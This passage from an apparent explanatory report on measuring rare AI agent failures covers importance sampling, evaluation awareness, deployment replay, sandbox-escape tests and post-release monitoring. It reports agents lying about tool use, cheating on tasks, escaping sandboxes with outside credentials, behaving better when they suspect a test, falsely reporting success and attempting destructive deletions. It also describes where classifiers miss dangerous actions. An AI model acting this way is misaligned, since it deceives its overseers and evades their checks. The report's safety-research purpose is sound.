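Long outputs make this problem more severe because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. If the copy is half as likely as the original to choose each token in a 20-token failure, it produces that failure about a million times less often than the original. Yang and colleagues monitor how much the observed weights vary during training, but they acknowledge this can't rule out failures the copy has never produced.

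The method was tested on 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In the most verifiable tests, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including the computing used to train the copy. For one group of ten events, it needed about 1,100 samples instead of 92 million to produce estimates within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Training a separate copy for each event took another 38,400 outputs, and overall the method used about 950 times less computing than plain sampling.

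However, these events were far simpler than an agent's failures. In most cases, the event was that a particular token appeared somewhere in 10 to 50 tokens of text. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million weights, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Events that involved three words gave smaller gains, even in outputs of only ten tokens:

| Event | Probability | Reduction in samples | Overall gain in efficiency |
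|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was" and "people", in that order | 1 in 9,700 | 113 times | 0.4 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 196 times | 11 times |

A gain below 1 means that plain sampling took less compute, as it did for the first event once training was counted. The last event was harder than the second because the copy had to cover every order of the words. An agent can usually delete a database in more ways than three words can be ordered, and it may write thousands of tokens and read many tool responses along the way.

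Yang and colleagues chose simple events because they could calculate the true probabilities from the model's word-by-word probabilities. Measuring a 1 in a billion probability to within about 10% by plain sampling would take around 100 billion runs. Nobody could do that for a real agent, so the only reason to trust an estimate of 1 in a billion for a database deletion would be that the method had worked elsewhere.

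### Two other approaches

Reichherzer and colleagues studied a more realistic failure, insecure code. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write a comparison of two secret codes that takes the same time whatever the input. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand attempts usually contain no failures.

The method makes failures common by reversing the change that safety training made to the model's word probabilities, then continuing in the same direction past the original model. At one setting, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The method then uses how quickly the failure rate changes at that setting to extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line between the two.

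Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. Reweighting the same failures was more accurate for short expressions, which could fail in only one way. For longer functions that could fail in several ways, it was sometimes far off because the altered model didn't fail in all of those ways. Extrapolating from a less extreme setting avoided the largest errors.

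Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They start many answers at once, pause them at intervals, and use the model's internal activations to group the partial answers by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. They then copy answers from the likelier groups and drop some of the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, an answer with a weight of 1/100 might become ten copies with a weight of 1/1,000 each.

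The estimate is unbiased for any grouping of the answers. But if the groups don't separate risky answers from safe ones, the method has little advantage over plain sampling, and a single estimate can still be far from the true value.

### What each method requires

| Method | Source of randomness | Access needed | Rarest event verified | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Inputs (starting positions) | Control of the inputs, and records of weaker versions | About 1 in 110,000 | Weaker versions fail in related ways |
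| Jones and colleagues | Inputs (queries) | Output probabilities, or many answers per query | The riskiest query in 90,000 | Test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the straight line continues |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | The model's weights and activations | About 1 in 10,000 | The steered copy covers the original's ways of failing |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | The model's weights, and the ability to train them | About 1 in a billion, for simple text events | The trained copy covers the original's ways of failing |
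| Reichherzer and colleagues | Outputs | Full word probabilities before and after safety training | About 1 in 100,000 | The failure rate follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale |

The last three methods are mainly for developers and for users of models with public weights. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't alter it but can still oversample dangerous conditions, as in the example with empty results. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* also estimates probabilities over prompts without access to a model's internals, though the tester must first specify how likely each prompt is.

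For agents, these methods are probably most practical today for failures with rates between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Counting such rare failures directly takes a lot of testing, but a developer can still check a few of the estimates that way.

### Failures nobody has defined

These methods can estimate the rate of a failure only if someone has defined it, because each needs a rule or a judge to decide whether a run has failed. If Replit had estimated how often its agent deletes live data, the estimate would not have measured how often the agent reports invented results.

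The definition also limits how small a rate the tester can measure, because these methods estimate how often the judge reports a failure. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 10,000. An agent that really fails once in a million runs would then appear to fail about once in 10,000, however good the sampling is. The tester would need to check the flagged runs by hand or use a stricter judge.

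If someone defines a new kind of failure later, the tester may be able to check saved outputs for it. Liu and colleagues show that their estimates remain unbiased when the definition changes, because every output came from the original model. Samples from an altered copy are less reusable. For example, a copy trained to delete records may almost never produce the false reports that the tester now wants to count.

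## Does behaviour in tests match behaviour in use?

An estimate made before release is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. It may behave differently because the test cases differ from the ones it handles later, or because it detects that it is being tested.

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives an example in which a developer tests a model by asking it to design and set up a company's security systems, and the model believes the job is real. If the developer then uses the model for a different kind of security work, the test results may still be misleading. Making the same test more convincing wouldn't help, because the only difference between the test and the later use is the kind of task.

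*Evaluation awareness* is a model's suspicion, right or wrong, that it is being tested. An agent may follow a rule such as "never delete live data" when it suspects a test and break it otherwise.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in several ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

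| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning concerns oversight | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its near-perfect score means that the tests were recognisable, but GPT-5.2 may not have recognised them while working on them. Statements in a model's reasoning are more direct evidence of recognition, but a model can notice a test without writing that down. Anthropic describes the evaluation awareness of its Mythos 5 model as "not always verbalized". Some researchers therefore look for signs of awareness in a model's activations.

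This makes a fall in mentions hard to interpret. According to Forkast, the testing group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the newer model may be worse at recognising tests or, more worryingly, may recognise them just as often and mention it less.

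An agent that mentions being tested has not necessarily changed its behaviour as a result. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of the runs where it mentions a test and in 10% of the others. Awareness of the test may have made it more careful, or the crudest scenarios may both prompt the most mentions and make the forbidden action easiest to spot. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to change the agent's awareness while keeping the task the same.

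### Replaying real conversations

Tests made from real conversations can reduce both problems. OpenAI's method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of an existing model.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
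5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex, so their main results are about chat.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and registered the forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

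GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For ordinary chat, replay seems to remove most of the clues that reveal a test.

### Forecasts compared with real use

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). A baseline using prompts that had made earlier models misbehave was right in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases cover only disallowed content, such as hate or violence, because the baseline had no prompts for the other categories. With smaller changes included, the simulation's lead shrank: it was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

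OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the predicted rates. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Here are five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
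|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. For fabricated facts, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been much more accurate. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. Forecasts are most useful in these categories, since a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

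### The calculator hacking case

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the search retrospectively.

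The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the mix of conversations the same as in real use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from that source. With a perfect copy of the real environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from what serves users, which they have since corrected.

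### Simulated tools for agents

Agent runs are harder to replay because one run can include hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could see the original run, the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

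The judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, which produced misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags as the comparison model, Sol, for more serious misaligned behaviour.

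Access to the original run also lets the simulator reproduce faults, such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The simulator works less well when the new agent takes a different path from the old one. If the new agent sends a database query that the old one never sent, the simulator has to make up the result, and it could easily return a normal list of customers where the real database would have returned nothing.

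### A trial with public conversations

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would perform better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

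An auditor could therefore get a rough estimate of how often a chat model misbehaves. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well. Williams and colleagues also didn't validate any public data for agents.

### Why replay misses rare stress

Replay takes its mix of conditions from past use, so it is a good way to estimate a new agent's ordinary failure rate, as long as usage stays much the same. But if stress was rare in the logs, it will be just as rare in the replay.

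Agent A from the first example encounters stress in 1 task in 100,000 and fails 80% of those tasks. A replay of 120,000 tasks would include about one stressed task on average, and A would have a 38% chance of completing the whole replay without a failure. A million tasks would include about ten stressed ones, and A would almost certainly fail at least one of them. But if stress occurred in only 1 task in 10 million, a million tasks would have a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

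A rare new kind of failure can be missed, because someone has to notice it. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the rate of any single new kind below about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues claim only that it is below about 0.003%, because they assume the audit needs ten examples to be sure of noticing a new kind, and they allow for up to ten new kinds.

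An operator who knows what to look for can search the logs for rare conditions and apply importance sampling to the replay. Extreme-value forecasts can also extend the results to a larger deployment. Neither method covers conditions that have never occurred, such as a fault in a newly added tool or an attack designed for the new agent. Replay also tests only the next response, so it misses what happens when a user or an attacker adapts to the agent over several turns.

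Testers therefore still have to invent some of the difficult conditions, and invented situations are easier to recognise as tests.

### The Mythos 5.2 sandbox results

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Anthropic reported fewer escapes from sandboxes when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results of tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox:

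| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

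The improvement could mean that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave a sandbox, or that it is more careful when it suspects a test. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and T its overall failure rate. If it never failed when suspicious, all its failures would come from the remaining runs. The failure rate in those runs can therefore be at most

T / (1 − a)

With T = 3.1% and a = 96%, this is about 78%. The sandbox result is therefore equally compatible with a model that never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test but usually does otherwise, and with a model that fails 3.1% of the time in both situations. The 78% is a worst case, and it uses the 96% from AISI's tests, which were not the same as Anthropic's. A model may also consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is.

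There is some evidence against the worst case. Anthropic also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, yet that model went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, so awareness alone evidently didn't stop it. Either Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave the sandbox, or it responds differently when it suspects a test.

These percentages don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, where few tasks offer a way out of a sandbox. Anthropic monitored completions from Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found workarounds of safety controls, and related permission problems, in fewer than 0.01% of them.

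### Experiments that change awareness

The most relevant experiment used Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave two versions of Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the researcher began the prompt with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

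| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line announcing the test, the newer version cheated 46 percentage points less often than the older one. Without it, the gap was 23 points, so about half of the improvement in this task disappeared. Even 23 points may overstate the real improvement, since Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test without being told.

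This was a few days' work on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative. Taking a shortcut is different from leaving a sandbox. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that awareness can change this model's behaviour. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, although it almost never cheated in most of the environments built as traps.

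An OpenAI experiment appears to have found the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The line given to Fable also hinted at the purpose of the test, which may explain part of the difference between the findings, and the models were different too.

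Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective. An agent might ignore a warning, for example, if it assumes the test is only about finishing the task. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries.

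Other researchers have found the effect people usually fear, that agents behave better when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, Apollo, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. An operator therefore can't correct a test result by a standard amount, because awareness can make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

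A model can also wrongly believe that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic investigated four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations where the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that takes more risks when it believes it is in a simulation could do real damage in such a case.

### Testing the test

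A developer could repeat the sandbox test on Mythos 5.2 while suppressing the activations linked to evaluation awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem steer models towards or away from test awareness this way in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*. If the failure rate returned to 39%, about 25 runs with suppression and 25 without would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise from 3.1% to 6.2% would take about 700 runs of each kind. The developer should also suppress some unrelated activations as a control, since altering any activations might make the model behave oddly.

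An operator who rents a model can't do this, but can make the test harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. For the agent that manages customer records, this suggests that a believable reason for the request matters more than realistic customer names.

The operator can then mix the test transcripts with real ones and ask a separate model to pick out the tests. If the model succeeds nearly every time, the agent could probably recognise the tests too, so its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence about real use. If the model does no better than chance, the agent may still have noticed something the model missed. Comparing test results with similar cases in the logs, as Hsu and Arnesen did, would show whether the agent behaves the same way in both,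 at least for conditions that have already occurred in use.

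## What can monitoring after release establish?

Once an agent is in use, its operator no longer has to guess which conditions it will meet, but still has to notice when it fails, and there are few settled methods for doing so. CAISI held three workshops on the subject in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated calls for trusted guidelines. Participants found it unclear "what exactly to monitor and how".

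### What each method sees

| Method | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | The database, files or web page after a run | Harm elsewhere, such as a leaked file |
| Check of actions | Each tool call | False reports, and harm from many small steps |
| Automated transcript review | The record of a run, usually read by another model | Failures that the model misjudges |
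| Random human audit | A sample of complete runs | Rare failures, because the sample is small |
| User reports | Results that users see | Failures that users can't see or don't report |
| The agent's own account | What the agent writes about its work | Failures the agent doesn't recognise or admit |

An agent's own reports can be almost useless for judging how often it fails. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher had two models attempt four browser tasks, 20 times each. After every run, a program checked the web page against a success condition that the agent had never seen. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success, and it never reported a failure. An operator who relied on these reports would have counted 160 clean runs and calculated an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate, when the actual rate was at least 57%.

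The researcher also logged one of the models out halfway through a task, and it reported the problem honestly in 18 of 20 runs. The experiment covered only a few simple tasks, but it suggests that agents may report an obvious interruption and still miss their own less obvious mistakes. If an agent reports no trouble, that is therefore little evidence that it succeeded, though any trouble it does report is worth investigating.

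Monitors can check an agent's actions without relying on its account of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks risky commands before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic found that including the explanations and output made the classifier worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. But without them, it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

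Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

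Anthropic sells the product. The testers may also have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and their job differed from that of auditors who read finished transcripts. Still, the decline over long sessions is a good reason to keep audits short and to include known failures to see whether the auditors notice them.

### How much monitoring an action needs

Checking everything thoroughly is expensive. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. The report, from a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends setting the level of monitoring by three factors:

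- the stakes, meaning how serious a failure could be;
- reversibility, meaning how easily someone could undo it;
- affordances, meaning what the agent's design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions.

For the agent that manages customer records, an operator might apply the first two like this:

| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for staff to edit | Low | Yes | Review a sample afterwards |
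| Edit a record and save the old version | High | Yes | Check every edit the same day |
| Email personal data to a customer | High | No | Check before sending |
| Delete records that have no backup | High | No | Block until a person approves |

The harder an agent's action is to reverse, the sooner an alert must arrive to prevent lasting harm. An operator can restore an edited record the next day, but can't recall data that strangers have already read. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

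Running a quick check on everything, then a thorough check on whatever it flags, can reduce the computing needed for monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% this way. But the second check can also clear actions that the first was right to flag. In auto mode, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real dangerous actions that got through rose from about 7% to 17%.

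Srikumar and Nguyen disagree with people who think operators should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted. But a restriction is the safer choice when an action is irreversible and the agent can do its job without it.

### Measuring monitor recall

Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 50,000 sessions, and staff find that 40 of the 200 are real failures. To estimate how many failures the monitor missed, they read 1,000 of the 49,800 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find one more. The estimates are

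missed failures ≈ 49,800 × 1/1,000 ≈ 50

recall ≈ 40 / (40 + 50) ≈ 45%

Including the missed failures raises the estimated failure rate from 8 to 18 in 10,000. But finding one failure in 1,000 sessions is compatible with about 1 to 277 missed failures. The 95% interval for recall, the share of failures the monitor catches, therefore runs from roughly 13% to 97%, so the operator knows that the monitor misses some failures but not whether it misses a few or most of them.

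If the monitor had missed 50 failures, the audit would have a 37% chance of finding none, and the monitor would then appear perfect. An audit that found nothing would support only a claim that recall is at least about 21%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the same problem in searches for legal documents. People who evaluate their own search have an incentive to check a small sample, because it is less likely to reveal something they missed.

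A larger audit helps, but so does choosing sessions more carefully. All three audits below lead to an estimate of about 50 missed failures:

| Unflagged sessions read | Failures found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of all 49,800 | 1 | 13% to 97% |
| 10,000 of all 49,800 | 10 | 30% to 63% |
| 1,000 of the 2,000 that contain a delete command | 25 | 35% to 55% |

The last audit requires a tenth as much reading as the second and gives a narrower interval. It works if the failure is an unapproved deletion and the log contains every command. For other failures, the operator would need to sample the remaining sessions too.

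*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends recording each case's probability of being audited, so that analysts can reweight the results. A failure found in a session with a 1 in 2 chance of selection counts as two failures, and one found in a session with a 1 in 50 chance counts as fifty. Auditors' mistakes also affect the estimates. If they notice only 80% of the failures in the unflagged sessions they read, the estimate of 50 missed failures rises to about 62, and recall falls to 39%.

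### Planted failures and real ones

Testers can narrow the interval for the monitor's recall, the share of failures it flags, with much less effort by planting failures. If a tester plants 200 failures and the monitor flags 90, its estimated recall on planted failures is 45%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%. The operator can use that figure to correct the bound on the agent's failure rate only if real failures are about as hard to spot as planted ones.

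Real failures may be harder to detect than synthetic ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, but 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few real cases, the confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 8% to 30%. The comparison also mixes different kinds of failure. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user's agreement is probably in question less often when data is being stolen.

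Even the figure from real cases may be too favourable, because those cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Testers can also choose unusually hard cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately vague about what the agent could change. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because some file edits never reached the classifier. It still missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach the classifier. The measured recall of the same product was therefore 83% or 19%, depending on the cases.

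Planted failures are more useful when testers base them on real ones and report recall separately for each type. Testers can check the recall figures against a random audit. If the monitor caught 90% of planted failures but the audit's interval for recall on real failures was 30% to 63%, the planted ones were probably too easy.

### Noticing that the failure rate has changed

An operator also needs to know whether an agent is getting worse. Comparing monthly totals can delay the discovery by weeks. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every result can avoid that delay, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a test on simulated monitoring streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

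A cumulative-sum chart is designed for continuous checking. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend it for monitoring surgeons. The chart keeps a running score that starts at zero, rises after each failure and falls slightly after each clean run:

new score = max(0, old score + m)

after a failure, m = ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

after a clean run, m = ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

Here p is the expected failure rate and R is the increase in the odds of failure that the operator wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen limit.

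Detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 failures in 10,000 runs means setting the expected failure rate p to 0.0002 and the ratio R to 2. Each failure adds about 0.69 to the score and each clean run subtracts about 0.0002, so about 3,500 clean runs cancel one failure. At the expected rate, failures come about 5,000 runs apart and the score keeps returning to zero, but at double the rate the score climbs because they come about 2,500 runs apart.

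*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives an approximation for the delay, which is the limit divided by the average rise per run. After the doubling, the average rise is

0.0004 × 0.693 − 0.0002 ≈ 0.000077

With a limit of 4, this gives about 52,000 runs. The actual average is closer to 42,000, because the score can't fall below zero and so loses less ground early on. A lower limit gives faster detection but more false alarms:

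| Limit | Average runs between false alarms | Average runs to notice the doubling | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | about 111,000 | about 18,500 | about 7 |
| 4 | about 1 million | about 42,000 | about 17 |

An agent that completes 1,000 runs a day takes six weeks to reach 42,000 runs. If the failure rate rose by a larger factor, such as tenfold, the same chart would raise an alarm much sooner, after about 3,500 runs and seven failures.

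These figures assume that the monitor catches every failure. If it consistently catches 45% of them, the chart takes about 93,000 runs to signal the doubling, and about 37 failures will have happened by then.

The floor at zero prevents a long clean record from hiding a recent decline. Steiner and Woodall compared the cumulative-sum chart with an older one that adds up expected minus observed deaths, so a surgeon's earlier good results can offset later deaths. In one simulation, surgeons with an expected death rate of 10% had six deaths in a row just before their hundredth patient. At that patient, the cumulative-sum chart was above its limit every time, but the older chart signalled only 32% of the time.

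### When the monitor itself changes

A rise in flagged failures may come from a change in the monitor rather than the agent, particularly if the monitor is a model that an outside supplier can update without notice. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of cases that people have already scored and having the monitor rescore them regularly. The cases never change, so a lasting shift in their scores means the monitor has changed.

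Li tested this with models that grade written answers. After a switch to a newer version of the grading model, the method correctly attributed the change in scores to the grader in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it also made the product appear worse, but the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. The fixed cases can't reveal every change, because a monitor may score them all as before but have become worse at recognising a failure they don't include.

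### Near misses and recoveries

A near miss is a run in which the agent attempted something dangerous but no harm resulted. A recovery is a run in which something went wrong and the agent, a person or a safeguard fixed it. Both are usually more common than harmful failures. For example, if a safeguard stops 90% of dangerous attempts, there will be nine near misses for every attempt that gets through.

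Anthropic describes three from its own use of Claude Code:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
- When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

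The classifier stopped all three, so a count of harmful outcomes would omit them, although each is evidence that the agent needed the safeguard. The first began with a failed upload, an ordinary fault that an operator could reproduce in a test to see how often the agent responds that way.

Suppose two agents each complete 10,000 runs without an unapproved deletion, and in 20 of each agent's runs a database query unexpectedly returns nothing. One agent stops and asks for help all 20 times. The other attempts a deletion 18 times, and a permission check blocks every attempt. Their failure counts are identical, but the second agent would be dangerous on a platform without the check. The check itself was also tested only 18 times, and blocking all 18 attempts is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 15%.

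Near misses can also give earlier warning of a change. If they normally occur in 20 of 10,000 runs, ten times as often as failures, a cumulative-sum chart detects a doubling of their rate after about 4,200 runs, compared with 42,000 for a doubling of the failure rate. This is useful only if near misses and failures have related causes and the safeguard hasn't become stricter.

Someone has to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier works. However, Anthropic had earlier measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% per harmless action. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so Gusto's figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous actions the classifier stopped.

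### Logging stress as well as failures

Monitoring shows how an agent handled the stress that occurred, so the log must include how often it occurred. Suppose database queries unexpectedly return nothing in 60 runs in March, and the agent deletes records without approval in 3 of them. In April, queries unexpectedly return nothing in only 5 runs, and the agent deletes nothing. An agent with an unchanged 5% failure rate under this stress would have a 77% chance of getting through those 5 runs without a failure, so the April result is only weak evidence that the agent improved.

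For each run, an operator could record the agent's version, any tool errors or empty results, any blocked actions, and whether the agent read outside material.

This record also improves the cumulative-sum chart by letting p vary from run to run, just as Steiner and Woodall adjust it for how ill each patient is. On a chart that expects 2 failures in 10,000 runs, March's three failures would add about 2.1 to the score, more than half of a limit of 4. If the chart expects a 5% failure rate when a query returns nothing, the same 60 runs produce a net decrease in the score. The adjusted chart would rise only if the agent got worse at handling empty results, not if empty results became more common.

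Keeping every detail of every run may cost too much. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies log a sample, such as 1 in 1,000 data packets. Sampling an agent's runs at that rate would miss most cases of rare stress. A condition that occurs in 1 run in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a million runs, and a 1 in 1,000 sample would probably include none of those cases. Keeping a short record of the conditions in every run, with full transcripts of all the stressed runs and a sample of the others, would preserve all 100.

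## What evidence would justify calling a deployed agent robust?

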